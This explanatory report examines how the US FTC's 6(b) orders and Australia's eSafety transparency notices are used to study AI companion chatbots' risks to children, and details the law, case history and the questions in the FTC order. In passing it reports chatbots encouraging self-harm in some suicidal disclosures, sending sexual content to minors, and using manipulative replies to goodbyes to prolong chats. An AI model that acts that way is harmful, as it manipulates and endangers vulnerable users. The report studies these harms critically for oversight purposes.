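# Compulsory information orders as a way for regulators to study AI companion risks

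## What is a compulsory information order, and why use one on AI companions?

A compulsory information order is a legally binding demand that a company answer a regulator's questions or hand over internal records. Some regulators can issue one before any rule covers a product, and without accusing the company of anything. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition, sent orders to seven companies whose chatbots people may come to treat as friends. Lawyers call these 6(b) orders, after section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency run wide-ranging studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. A month later Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sent "transparency notices" to four companion services asking how they protected children, according to its *Findings from transparency notices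 on AI companion apps*. The company behind Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, received both an FTC order and an Australian notice.

### Companions and general-purpose chatbots

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company offers, or that a person uses, as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. Character.AI and Replika, which advertises itself as a friend without judgment or drama, clearly fit this definition. It is harder to apply to ChatGPT and Gemini, which their makers sell as tools for many tasks. However, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) points out that such chatbots can recall earlier conversations and reply in a conversational tone, and that they often do not steer away from intimate subjects.

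Some definitions of AI companions depend on what the company intends. The CHAT Act, a bill in the US Congress, would cover only software whose "primary purpose" is to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) instead includes any AI system that provides companionship to its user, whatever the designer intended.

The best evidence on how far the two categories overlap comes from a survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, which eSafety ran in February and March 2026. In *Talking to machines*, Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) sorted the products into "assistants" and "companions" by their marketing, then asked children how they used them. Half of the children who had used an assistant had used it for something personal, such as getting health advice, talking through their feelings or hanging out. Surprisingly,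 the share among companion users was slightly lower, at 45%. Herbert and colleagues suspect that some children were reluctant to admit such use, or that the questions missed part of it. Companion users were more likely to socialise, role-play or flirt with the chatbot (43%, against 28% of assistant users), while assistant users were more likely to ask for personal advice. The companion figures are rough because they come from only 77 children.

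Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises the state legislature, concluded that the distinction between chatbots sold for companionship and other chatbots is not useful for policy. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026) argues that the risks come from the language models and design features that both kinds share. It also cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that only 5% of people who turned to AI for emotional support used a chatbot sold for companionship.

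JCOTS's own evidence suggests that goes a little too far. It describes a study in which researchers simulated teenagers in crisis on 25 chatbots. The general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the companions. The label therefore marks a large difference in safety, but a regulator who looks only at self-described companions will miss most of the use of chatbots for companionship. The FTC's list of recipients covers both groups, including OpenAI and Google's parent Alphabet as well as Character.AI.

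### The suspected harms

Four worries about AI companions recur. First, sexual content can reach minors. Among Australian teenagers who had used an assistant or companion, 5% told Herbert and colleagues that one had shown them sexual images or engaged in sexual chat. Second, chatbots can respond badly to suicidal users. In chat logs from 19 people who reported severe psychological harm, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in only 56.4% of the cases where a user disclosed suicidal thoughts, and facilitated or encouraged it in almost 10%, according to JCOTS. Third, users can become emotionally dependent, and design may contribute. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2025 experiment in which manipulative replies to a user's goodbye kept people chatting for longer. Fourth, intimate disclosures can be exposed. In 2025, more than 300,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's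 company xAI, leaked, and some contained names and passwords.

Nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence how common these harms are or how much of the damage the chatbots cause. JCOTS found little evidence of causal effects across whole populations, and Knox and colleagues present most of their causal claims as hypotheses for later testing. Findings on loneliness are mixed. In one study that the Congressional Research Service reviews, companions gave users momentary relief from loneliness throughout a week of use, while in another, lonelier people spent more time on the platforms and became even lonelier.

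The framing is also disputed. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warns of a moral panic and tells legislators to drop the "addiction" narrative. But Ambrose accepts that recent child suicides show a need for regulation, and asks for more transparency and research funding, so people who disagree about the size of the problem can still agree that the data are poor.

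### How many young people use them

In the eSafety survey, 79% of children had used an assistant or a companion at some point, and 8% had used a companion, equivalent to about 200,000 children across Australia. In the previous four weeks, 4% had used a companion. Use was more common among children with a diagnosed mental health condition (17%), who may also be harmed most by a bad reply.

JCOTS reports a much higher figure from the United States, where 72% of teenagers surveyed by Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, had used AI companions. The countries and age ranges differ, but different definitions probably explain most of the gap between 72% and Australia's 8%. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Common Sense figures may include general-purpose chatbots that teenagers used as companions. When the Pew Research Center asked American teenagers about products by name,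 9% said they used Character.AI, which is close to the Australian result.

Asking whether people seek mental health advice from chatbots avoids the problem of labels. Nearly one fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 did so in 2025, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, published in November 2026 by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. When it was published, the US Food and Drug Administration had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 19.2% for the same age group, up from 13.1% a year earlier, and most of these young people had told nobody. In Australia, 43% of parents whose child had used a companion knew about it, compared with 85% of parents whose child had used an assistant.

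### What companies know and outsiders do not

The companies are in a much better position because they hold the chat logs, the usage data, the results of their own safety tests and the complaints. They may also hold records of safety measures that staff proposed and managers turned down. The FTC order covers some of this information, including the mitigation measures a company considered for different age groups, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*. Even a simple count can be unavailable to everyone else. It took a legal notice from the eSafety Commissioner to establish that Character.AI had confirmed 3,164 user reports about pornography in three months of 2025.

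Outsiders have to rely on four weaker sources. The first is lawsuits. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five over wrongful deaths. Court filings can be detailed, but they start from the worst outcomes and cannot show how typical those are. The second is leaks. A Reuters investigation revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed "romantic or sensual" chats with children, which the public learned only because the document leaked.

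Surveys reach ordinary users but depend on what people will admit. Herbert and colleagues recruited children through parents in an online panel, and caution that the children may have underreported companion use for fear of disapproval.

Researchers can also use test accounts to pose as users. A Stanford laboratory and Common Sense Media spent four months testing popular chatbots this way (Klein, 2025, *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, Education Week). Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) rated the risk to teenagers seeking mental health support as "unacceptable". Such tests show what a chatbot can say to a 14-year-old, but not how many real 14-year-olds have been told the same thing.

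None of this evidence shows how common harm is among users. The 19 people who handed over their chat logs supplied more than 390,000 messages, but researchers chose them because they reported harm. To estimate a rate, someone has to count cases across all users, and only the company can do that. JCOTS calls this problem "information asymmetry" and sees a precedent in social media, where hard facts about safety came out slowly through whistleblowers, journalists and lawsuits.

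### Four ways to get an answer

Suppose a regulator wants to know how many minors use an AI companion after midnight. The question is sensible because in one study of posts by self-described teenagers on a Character.AI forum, lost sleep appeared alongside obsessive use and withdrawal symptoms. A company can easily investigate it, since its servers can log the time of every message. A survey would work less well because children would have to admit to the habit on a questionnaire they received through a parent.

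Companies voluntarily publish some research of this sort. In 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, released studies of how people use their chatbots for emotional support. But the company chooses the question, the period and the definition of a minor, and it can keep the result to itself. It has good reason to publish the number of teenagers online at 1 a.m. if that number is low, and to withhold it if it is high. A regulator that relied on voluntary disclosure would therefore hear least from the services it most needs to know about.

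A legislature could instead create a standing duty to report, which requires every company above some threshold to file the same figures on a schedule. Two Virginia bills proposed such duties, though neither has become law. House Bill 635 would have required public quarterly reports on matters such as how often a chatbot redirected users to mental health help. Senate Bill 796 would have given companies 15 days to tell the state's attorney general about any known death, suicide attempt or severe injury linked to their chatbot. Standing duties produce figures that people can compare from one quarter to the next, which a single request cannot do. But the drafters must decide in advance what to ask. If they left the hour of use off the list, companies would not have to report the midnight figure, and adding it later could mean changing the law.

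A demand in a law enforcement investigation is far more narrowly targeted. The FTC's version is the civil investigative demand, which is similar to a subpoena. Under the U.S. Code (2011), the agency may issue one when it has "reason to believe" that someone holds material or information relevant to unfair or deceptive practices, or to antitrust violations. If a company had promised parents that teenagers' accounts lock at midnight, investigators could demand the number of teenagers who chat after midnight, and a large number would be evidence of deception. Without such a suspicion, the FTC would have little basis for the demand, because no federal law forbids a 15-year-old to chat with a companion at 1 a.m. The answer would also concern only one company and one possible violation, and the public might not see it unless the FTC brought a case.

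The FTC can issue a 6(b) study order without suspecting a violation, and it writes the questions. It could define a minor as anyone under 18, define a companion by use instead of marketing, set midnight by the user's local time, specify a month, and ask how the company determined users' ages. It could also ask seven companies identical questions and compare their replies. Companies answer with a "special report", a sworn written response with documents, and the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each chatbot company 45 days to file. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the FTC can go to federal court if a recipient fails to comply, that the recipient can petition to narrow or cancel the order, and that the process usually produces a staff report. Australia's transparency notices are similar, but they are used to measure companies against a government standard, the Basic Online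 Safety Expectations. The eSafety Commissioner made clear that choosing the four services that received notices implied no particular view of their compliance.

Compulsory information orders suit AI companions rather well because the suspected harms are serious but nobody has measured them properly, people disagree about which products count as companions, and in many places there was no specific rule for a company to have broken when the questions went out. However, an order cannot produce information that the company never collected. None of the four services in the Australian inquiry had robust age assurance, meaning a dependable way to verify, estimate or infer a user's age. If a regulator asked for data on minors using a service after midnight, a service that relies on self-declared ages would leave out every child who had entered an adult's date of birth.

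## What makes a company answer the US regulator, and what can it refuse?

Congress gave the FTC its power to demand reports in 1914, in the act that created the agency. Under section 6(b) of that act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, the FTC can require companies to file "reports or answers in writing to specific questions" about their "organization, business, conduct, practices, management, and relation to other corporations, partnerships, and individuals". The FTC sets the form and deadline for the answers and can require them under oath. The exemptions for banks, federal credit unions and common carriers do not cover chatbot companies.

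### From the resolution to the sworn report

The companion study began on 10 September 2025, when the agency's three commissioners adopted the FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies*. They cited media reports that some companies had released companions without adequately checking how these might harm children. They authorised staff to use "any and all compulsory process", and listed the FTC's powers to issue subpoenas and civil investigative demands alongside section 6. If a company answered evasively, staff could probably escalate to those powers without a new resolution.

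In a covering letter dated the same day as the orders, the FTC's secretary asked each company for a telephone call by 25 September to discuss the timing and format of its answers (Tabor, 2025). The FTC also gave companies 14 days from receiving the order to identify any question they could not fully answer and to name whoever held the information. This is useful because a company that runs a companion may license the underlying language model from another firm, which will know more about how the model works.

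The company can negotiate the scope of the order at this stage. In the order, the FTC encourages recipients to propose narrower searches and says that staff will discuss changes to the definitions and questions. Outsiders do not see these negotiations, so the companies may have supplied less than the published order requests.

The official who swears to the special report must have prepared it or supervised the work. If the company cannot answer fully, it must give what it has and explain the gap. It can withhold legally privileged documents, such as advice from its lawyers, but it must list them in a log detailed enough for FTC staff to judge each claim. A company facing lawsuits over users' deaths has good reason to involve lawyers in its safety reviews, and may then claim privilege over some of the most revealing documents.

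If a company petitions to limit or cancel the order, the decision falls to the full Commission, the same body that issued it (FTC, 2025). The commissioners can be hard to persuade. In January 2026 the FTC sent the American Academy of Pediatrics a civil investigative demand about the marketing of treatments for gender dysphoria in minors. The academy petitioned to quash it, and the agency's chairman denied the petition in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (Ferguson, 2026).

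### What refusal costs

A company that ignores a 6(b) order faces a daily penalty only after the FTC sends it a notice of default and a 30-day grace period ends. The maximum is $698 a day, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. That figure dates from January 2025 and did not rise in 2026 because the White House budget office cancelled the year's inflation adjustments. The FCC (2026), the telecommunications regulator, explained the cancellation when it froze its own penalties.

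Suppose a company received its order on 15 September 2025 and did nothing. Its report would have been due 45 days later, on 30 October. If the notice of default had arrived the next day, the penalty would have started in early December and reached about $255,000 after a full year, a trivial amount for Alphabet. For comparison, a company that knowingly breaks an FTC rule can owe up to $53,088 for each violation. The penalty for ignoring a 6(b) order was once even smaller, at $100 a day according to an older version of the FTC's overview.

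The stronger threat is a court order to comply, because a company that defied it would risk punishment for contempt. The FTC also warns recipients that federal law penalises false reports, and an executive may worry much more about personally swearing to a false answer than about the company paying $698 a day.

### Fishing, burden and other objections

The main legal test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The FTC had ordered Morton Salt and others to stop certain practices, and then used a 6(b) order to demand a report on their compliance, according to *United States v. St. Regis Paper Company* (1960), a later decision by a federal trial court in New York. The government sued to obtain the reports and collect penalties. The trial court in *Morton Salt* dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that the FTC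 stays within its powers if the inquiry falls under its authority, "the demand is not too indefinite and the information sought is reasonably relevant".

The companion order would probably pass. Section 6(b) covers a company's "conduct" and "practices", which must include how it tests a chatbot and whom it allows to use it. The FTC also defined 32 terms in the order, including the ages that count as "Teen". The order's weakest point is its definition of a negative impact, which covers any actual or potential adverse effect related even partly to the product. A company could argue that this definition is too indefinite, but it would have to explain why it had not asked FTC staff to clarify it.

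Companies that receive such orders often object that the regulator is looking for wrongdoing without evidence of any. But in Morton Salt, the U.S. Supreme Court said that agencies have "a legitimate right to satisfy themselves" that corporate behaviour is consistent with the law and the public interest. It also rejected arguments based on the constitutional protections against unreasonable searches and unfair procedure.

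Courts still refuse to enforce some fishing expeditions. In *Federal Trade Commission v. W Turner*, an appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Vance, refused to enforce an FTC subpoena about Glenn Turner's finances. The FTC already had an order against Turner and wanted to know whether he had enough money to be worth suing. The companion order also includes questions about money, such as monthly revenue by age group, but the FTC wants those figures to study how companies profit from keeping people talking, a purpose that is much easier to defend.

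A company that objects to an order as too burdensome faces two obstacles. In *Morton Salt*, the Supreme Court held that judges may expect a company to ask the FTC for easier terms before they call an order excessive, which the companies in that case had never done. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, noted that courts do not usually cut back a demand unless compliance threatens to seriously hinder or unduly disrupt a company's normal business. Alphabet could hardly claim such disruption, but a start-up with a dozen employees might have a better case, especially against an order that calls for every relevant complaint since January 2022.

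The biggest test of section 6(b) came a year later in the D.C. Circuit's *Appeal of FTC Line of Business Report Litigation* (1978), which concerned two large statistical surveys. For the Line of Business survey, the FTC ordered about 450 of the largest US manufacturers to break down their 1974 revenues, costs, profits and assets using a uniform list of markets. The FTC planned to add up the figures for each market, find where profits were unusually high, and choose industries to investigate. For the other survey, Corporate Patterns, it asked 1,100 companies for the value of their 1972 shipments by type of product.

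180 recipients of the first survey and 390 of the second asked the FTC to cancel its orders. The FTC refused, but it dropped a requirement that each company rank itself in every product category, after accepting that this was too burdensome. Companies that still refused to comply argued in court that the FTC should have gone through rulemaking before sending out its questionnaires. The D.C. Circuit disagreed because it considered a demand for a report to be an investigation, which doesn't have to follow rulemaking procedures. Under that ruling, the FTC did not have to publish its questions about AI companions in draft and invite comments on them.

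The companies also argued that the FTC could not demand figures they had already given to the Census Bureau, because the law protects the confidentiality of census reports. The court read that law as protecting a company's file copy of its census form, but held that the FTC could still ask for the underlying numbers.

The FTC won in court, but the process took years. It began designing the Line of Business form in 1970, sent the orders for 1974 data in August 1975 and was still in court in 1978. When the GAO approved the form for the fourth time, it told the FTC to start weighing the programme's benefits against its costs. In 1980 Congress gave the companies some protection by restricting line-of-business data to statistical uses and banning the FTC from disclosing them in a way that would identify the company that supplied them.

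### Why the FTC stopped at seven

The GAO was involved because a federal law limited how much paperwork agencies could impose on the public. Since 1980 a successor, the Paperwork Reduction Act, has given the job of reviewing agencies' questions to the White House budget office. An agency generally needs that office's clearance before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies. It must publish its plan, take comments for 60 days, and then submit the questions for review while the public gets another 30 days to comment. The process can easily take half a year. If an agency skips a required clearance, the act protects recipients from penalties for ignoring the questions.

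The FTC can avoid the clearance process by sending its questions to nine companies or fewer, as it does in many of its studies. Its seven orders on AI companions needed no clearance, so it could send them as soon as the commissioners had approved the resolution. This speed is a large advantage because AI companions change every few months.

The FTC's sample leaves out most companies in the market. Seven well-chosen companies can account for a large share of users, but the FTC did not send an order to the maker of Replika or to three of the four services in the Australian inquiry. It cannot use seven hand-picked companies to estimate how common a practice is across the industry. It may also miss the worst practices if small companion apps have fewer people working on safety than OpenAI does.

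### What the FTC has to keep secret

A company cannot withhold information from the FTC merely because it is a trade secret, but the law limits what the FTC can do with the information afterwards. Section 6(f) lets the FTC publish what is in the public interest, but not trade secrets or confidential commercial and financial information. Until 1980 the exception covered only trade secrets and the names of customers. Section 21 sets out the procedures for confidential treatment. In the covering letter, Tabor promised that the FTC would report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form, and would usually give a company ten days' notice before disclosing anything the company had marked as confidential.

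These rules are harder to follow when the sample is small. An average across 450 manufacturers reveals little about any one of them. But if the FTC reported that users of one unnamed service spent two hours a day talking to invented characters, most readers would guess Character.AI. Averaging two companies' figures wouldn't solve the problem, since each company could use its own figure to work out its rival's. The FTC may have to blur or leave out some of the comparisons that would be most useful to parents and legislators.

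Other parts of government can see more than the public. Under section 6(f), the FTC can share confidential material with federal and state law enforcement agencies if they certify that they will protect it and use it only for law enforcement. The FTC also cannot withhold the material from Congress, even if it contains trade secrets, as the D.C. Circuit confirmed in *Federal Trade Commission v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corporation*. A chatbot company's lawyers therefore have to assume that a state attorney general investigating the company may eventually read its special report. This gives them a reason to draft it carefully, and probably to volunteer as little as possible.

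### What happens to users' conversations

These secrecy rules were not written with users in mind. Section 6(f) protects commercial and financial information, which does not include a teenager's conversation with a chatbot. Users have to rely on a different law, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) of 1986, which restricts when companies that carry or store people's messages can give those messages to the government. Investigators usually need a warrant to get the content of messages.

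In a notice at the end of its questions, the FTC says it does not seek any information that ECPA prohibits a company from disclosing. It then tells companies covered by the act not to hand over customers' records or communications, "other than the content, records, and information specifically requested in this Order". This is confusing because a company could think the exception requires it to hand over some of what the FTC had just excluded. The sensible reading is that the exclusion still applies, since an agency cannot override an act of Congress in a questionnaire. The FTC tells companies with questions to contact its lawyers before they send anything.

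It is also unclear how far ECPA covers companion chats. Congress wrote the act long before companion chatbots existed, with services such as email in mind, where a company passes messages between people. Someone talking to a Character.AI character is exchanging messages with the company's own software. The FTC left the question open by applying its instruction only "to the extent that" a company counts as a provider regulated by ECPA.

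The FTC mostly requested information about conversations, such as how often chatbots produced sexual content for each age group. The agency could still receive some text from the conversations. It ordered companies to supply complaints with identifying details removed, and a complaint can include text from the chat that prompted it. It also requested representative samples of chatbot output on certain subjects, and its definition of output includes transcripts. Companies must speak to FTC staff before sending health information that could identify someone.

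This is a reasonable compromise on privacy, but it weakens the study. If a company reports that 0.1% of its chatbot's replies to minors were sexual, the FTC cannot read the logs to check whether it would have classified them the same way.

### When a demand punishes speech

The First Amendment's protection of free speech can block an FTC demand if the agency is using it to retaliate against a critic. The main recent test is a dispute over a civil investigative demand, not a 6(b) order. In November 2023 Media Matters, a media-monitoring non-profit, reported that advertisements on Elon Musk's social network X had appeared next to antisemitic posts. X sued Media Matters, and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri demanded records from the non-profit until federal courts stopped them. In May 2025 the FTC sent its own 16-page demand for twenty categories of information, including editorial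 methods and budgets. The demand omitted the legally required explanation of the suspected violation.

A federal trial judge blocked the demand in August 2025 as likely retaliation. The FTC appealed and asked for the block to be lifted in the meantime, but two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel refused in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025). The FTC mainly argued that Media Matters had sued too early. Normally a company that objects to an FTC demand must wait until the agency asks a court to enforce it, because an unenforced demand is thought to do no harm. The rule dates from a 1927 Supreme Court case in which steel and coal companies were trying to avoid filing monthly reports under section 6.

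Media Matters had evidence that this one did. Its editors had held back a story about the FTC, and some partner organisations had stopped communicating with it. The judges reasoned that if Media Matters had to wait, the FTC could suppress its reporting indefinitely by never going to court. They also found enough evidence of a retaliatory motive for this early stage of the case. Before becoming chairman, Ferguson had called for investigations of advertising boycotts and promised to stand up to "the radical left". He then hired senior staff who had insulted Media Matters. However, the judges stressed that the facts were "presumably unique" and warned that Media Matters still had "a number of daunting legal hurdles" to clear.

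The appeals court heard arguments in April 2026, and within days the FTC withdrew its demand for Media Matters' records and two similar demands. The agency had said it needed the records to investigate advertising boycotts, and it dropped the demands after settling related claims against major advertisers, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026). *FTC Settles With Watchdog Journalism Non-Profit "Media Matters For America"* (Bensur, 2026) reports that the FTC promised not to issue a comparable demand when the two sides settled on 4 May. Media Matters (2026) called this a "complete and total victory", but the settlement also meant that the appeals court did not give a final ruling. The court's last decision on whether the demand was lawful remains its refusal in October 2025 to lift the block on it.

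Other groups have since used the same argument. Three days after the settlement, a judge in Washington blocked FTC demands to two medical organisations that support gender-affirming care, again as likely retaliation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Pauses FTC Probe into Transgender Health Provider Groups* (2026). But the Washington court declined to step in when the FTC later sued one of them in Texas. It held that having to face a lawsuit there did not in itself violate the organisation's right to free speech (Tushnet, 2026, *DDC won't protect World Professional Association for Transgender Health against FTC/WD Tex*).

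A chatbot company would struggle to challenge an order the way Media Matters did. It would have to show that the FTC sent the order because of something the company had said, but seven companies received the order and the commissioners gave child safety as their reason. The company might argue that a chatbot's replies are themselves protected speech, but it would still need evidence of retaliation or of harm that was already happening. Without that evidence, under the 1927 rule, it could contest the order only by refusing to answer and waiting for the FTC to sue. A large company could afford the penalty of $698 a day for years.

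## What did the US regulator ask seven chatbot companies?

The FTC sent its orders on AI companions to Alphabet, Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Meta owns Instagram, but Instagram probably received its own order because the FTC told recipients not to collect information from separately incorporated subsidiaries, so an order to Meta alone might have missed some of Instagram's records.

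The commissioners approved the orders 3–0. The FTC normally has five commissioners, but President Trump had removed the two Democrats earlier in 2025, as Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* notes. Each company had 45 days to answer 23 "specifications", some with ten or more parts. Most specifications cover the period from 1 January 2022 until the day the company finishes complying. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the FTC should be able to follow most of these products from their launch. The FTC set no start date for five specifications, including those on age limits and internal research.

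### Why the commissioners wanted a study

The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information* begins with praise for AI's "remarkable promise" and a commitment to leave the industry room to innovate. The commissioners worried, however, that a companion might teach children to do something violent or illegal, or draw them into obscene role-play. They also thought that children might confide in a chatbot that talks like a friend, and that the company might then sell what the children had said.

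Two commissioners explained their votes separately. Melissa Holyoak had called for such a study in speeches that April and June. In *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) cited press reports that employees may have warned their companies about releasing companions without doing enough to protect young users.

The *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) opens with Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. A lawsuit alleges that the chatbot reinforced Raine's suicidal thoughts. Meador also cites newspaper reports of sexual conversations between chatbots and underage users. He argues that the FTC should not hesitate to act if later investigations find legal violations.

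Meador wanted to know "whether and why" the most advanced models behave like this. The study will probably reveal more about whether they do than about why. The FTC asked how companies trained and tested their models, but companies may have no explanation to give under oath. Meador's statement quotes the White House's AI Action Plan, which concedes that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output.

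All of this evidence came from journalists and lawsuits. None of the three documents includes an estimate of how often chatbots harm children, and much of the order is meant to get one.

### A definition that covers ChatGPT

The FTC defined an AI companion product as a program that uses generative AI and "can simulate human-like communication" with its user. Its examples include emotional support, educational or professional advice, and entertainment. The word "can" means that a product counts if it is capable of such conversation, regardless of how the company markets it or why a person uses it. ChatGPT therefore qualifies even when it is helping with chemistry homework. Read literally, the definition also covers a bank's customer service chatbot if it runs on a language model.

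The FTC's broad scope is useful because OpenAI and Alphabet cannot avoid the questions by saying they do not make companions, which the CHAT Act's "primary purpose" test might have let them do. The FTC also included products that a company is still developing or plans to release in the United States.

However, the usage figures will be harder to interpret. If a 15-year-old spends 40 minutes revising chemistry with ChatGPT and 20 minutes talking about being lonely, OpenAI would report an hour of companion use. An hour on Character.AI is much more likely to be spent with an invented friend, so simply comparing the two services could mislead. The FTC's questions about how companies categorise users' behaviour may help it distinguish the two kinds of use, but only if the companies already separate them.

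The FTC divided users into children (under 13), teens (13 to 17), young adults (18 to 24) and everyone aged 25 or older. If a company already uses other age ranges below 25, it must report on those as well. Those ranges could separate 13-year-olds from 17-year-olds, who may use companions very differently.

### Revenue and time

Specification 7 deals mostly with money. Companies must report monthly revenue and profit for each product, and break the revenue down by age group and by source, which might include subscriptions, advertising, in-app purchases and the sale of users' data. If teenagers made up 10% of a service's users but brought in 25% of its advertising revenue, the company would have a strong financial reason to keep them. Legislators could also use the figures to estimate how much a ban on minors would cost the company.

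The FTC asked whether the companies have found a link between revenue and engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product. It also asked which features were designed to lengthen conversations and which others had that effect. The companies must hand over growth plans and investor presentations, in which they may be more candid than they are with parents. They must also say how many employees work on safety and how many on engagement.

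Each company must list its 100 most popular characters for every year and age group, ranked by number of users, frequency of chats and length of chats. A character that ranked 90th for users but first for chat length would probably have a small and very devoted following.

In Specification 8, the FTC asked how many people use each product every month and how much time they spend on it. It requested the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile for sessions per day, minutes per session, minutes per day and per month, and the number of characters a person has talked to. The median is the level that half of users exceed, and the 95th percentile is the level that only the top 5% exceed.

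An invented example shows why the FTC wanted all three. Imagine two services, each with 100 teenage users:

| Minutes per day | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 lightest users | 10 | 10 |
| The next 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The next 12 | 45 | 45 |
| The 8 heaviest users | 60 | 300 |
| **Median** | 10 | 10 |
| **75th percentile** | 20 | 20 |
| **95th percentile** | 60 | 300 |

A company could truthfully tell parents that the typical teenager on either service chats for 10 minutes a day. The 75th percentile is also the same for both services. Only the 95th percentile shows that Service B has a group of teenagers who talk to a chatbot for five hours a day. The averages differ, at about 20 and 39 minutes, but nobody could tell from an average alone whether all of Service B's users chat a little longer or a few of them chat much longer.

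Even the 95th percentile can miss heavy use. If only four teenagers on Service B chatted for five hours and the other four heavy users chatted for 45 minutes, its 95th percentile would drop to 45 minutes, below Service A's. On a service with a million teenage users, the same 4% would be 40,000 people.

The result also depends on which users the company counts. The FTC defined a user as someone in the United States who has visited the product, and did not specify whether the daily figures should include people who did not use it that day. If Service B added 100 teenagers with dormant accounts to its calculation, its 95th percentile would fall from five hours to 45 minutes without any change in behaviour. FTC staff would need to settle this with all seven companies before comparing their answers.

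Specification 8, one of 23 in the order, requires 21 figures a month for each of the four main age groups and for all users together. A company that ran a single companion from January 2022 through October 2025 would have to report more than 4,800 figures for that period.

### Sexual content and rejected safeguards

In specification 9, the FTC asked what the companies tell people about their products, including their statements about risks, what they told app stores about suitable ages, and any claims about characters that pose as licensed professionals. The FTC can then compare these public statements with what the companies knew internally.

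Specification 10 requires each company to explain how it decided whether to allow sexual conversations, how it trained its chatbot to handle them, and how its decisions affected how much sexual content minors saw. Each company must also supply statistics by age group. For example, if a company loosened its filters in March and sexual replies to 15-year-olds doubled in April, the FTC should be able to see both events and ask who approved the change.

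The statistics may be hard to compare because the FTC did not define "sexually themed". One company might count a kiss in a romantic story, while another counts only explicit descriptions. The first company could then look worse than the second, even if the second exposes minors to more explicit material.

Specifications 11 and 12 cover the period before release. Companies must state how they trained and tested each product and which language model it uses. For the 25 characters most popular with each age group, they must provide the hidden instructions that shape each character's behaviour. They must also report the tests they ran for negative impacts, the thresholds a product had to meet, and the job title of whoever approved its release.

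The most valuable answers may be about safeguards that companies rejected. Suppose a companion company tested a one-hour daily limit for teenagers, found that it reduced late-night use but also cut total use by a fifth, and then dropped the idea. The company would have to disclose the test, explain why it rejected the limit, and describe how it had weighed the effect on users' experience. A researcher with a test account could discover that the app had no time limit, but not that the company had tested one and found that it reduced late-night use.

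This part of the study relies on good records. The FTC's definition of a document includes chat messages and drafts, but if an engineer suggested a time limit only in conversation and the idea went no further, there may be no record of it.

### After release: monitoring, age checks and complaints

Specifications 13 and 14 cover what companies did once people were using their products. The companies must explain how they look for harm, for example with automated classifiers, human reviewers or a complaints system, and which safeguards they added, removed or rejected afterwards.

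In specification 15, the FTC asked for every rule, regardless of date, on what characters may do and what content a chatbot may produce. Meta would have to hand over the internal rules that Reuters exposed, along with any earlier or later versions.

The FTC also asked for a record of each reply that a company had linked to a negative impact, and of each user message that broke its rules. Each entry must include the date, the user's age group and the company's response. For a service with millions of users, this list could be enormous, and the larger companies probably asked to narrow it. The request also makes companies harder to compare, because a company that monitors its chatbot closely will report more bad replies than one that hardly looks.

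Specification 16 is about age assurance. Companies must describe the methods they use to check ages, the methods they considered, and why they rejected any of them. They must also explain what happens when a user reveals their age in conversation. For example, if someone with an adult account says they have a seventh-grade maths test, the company might move the account to a version for teenagers, ask for proof of age, or do nothing.

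In specification 17, the FTC asked how many complaints indicated that a user was or might be under 13. The answer matters legally because the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act generally requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) explains that the law applies to services directed at children and to those with "actual knowledge" that they are collecting a child's information. A company that reports many such complaints will find it hard to argue later that it did not know children were using its product.

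Companies must count complaints by month, topic and age group, and state how many they investigated. To capture complaints that a company does not regard as evidence of harm, the FTC also requires each company to report on its ten most common complaint topics, excluding technical faults and subjects it already treats as negative impacts. If hundreds of parents complained that their children could not stop chatting, the company would have to include those complaints even if it considered long chats a success.

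Specification 17 also covers the warnings that worried Holyoak. The FTC demanded all documents about concerns that employees, agents or contractors had raised, including the company's analysis and any response. These documents could show when a company first learned of a problem, which complaint totals alone cannot.

### Internal research and personal data

The FTC defined research broadly to include surveys, interviews, outside studies that the company has read, and A/B tests, in which a company gives two groups of users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Under specification 19, companies must disclose research on any link between their products and either negative impacts or the time people spend on them. For each study, they must give the dates, the number and ages of the subjects, the method, the findings and any recommendations.

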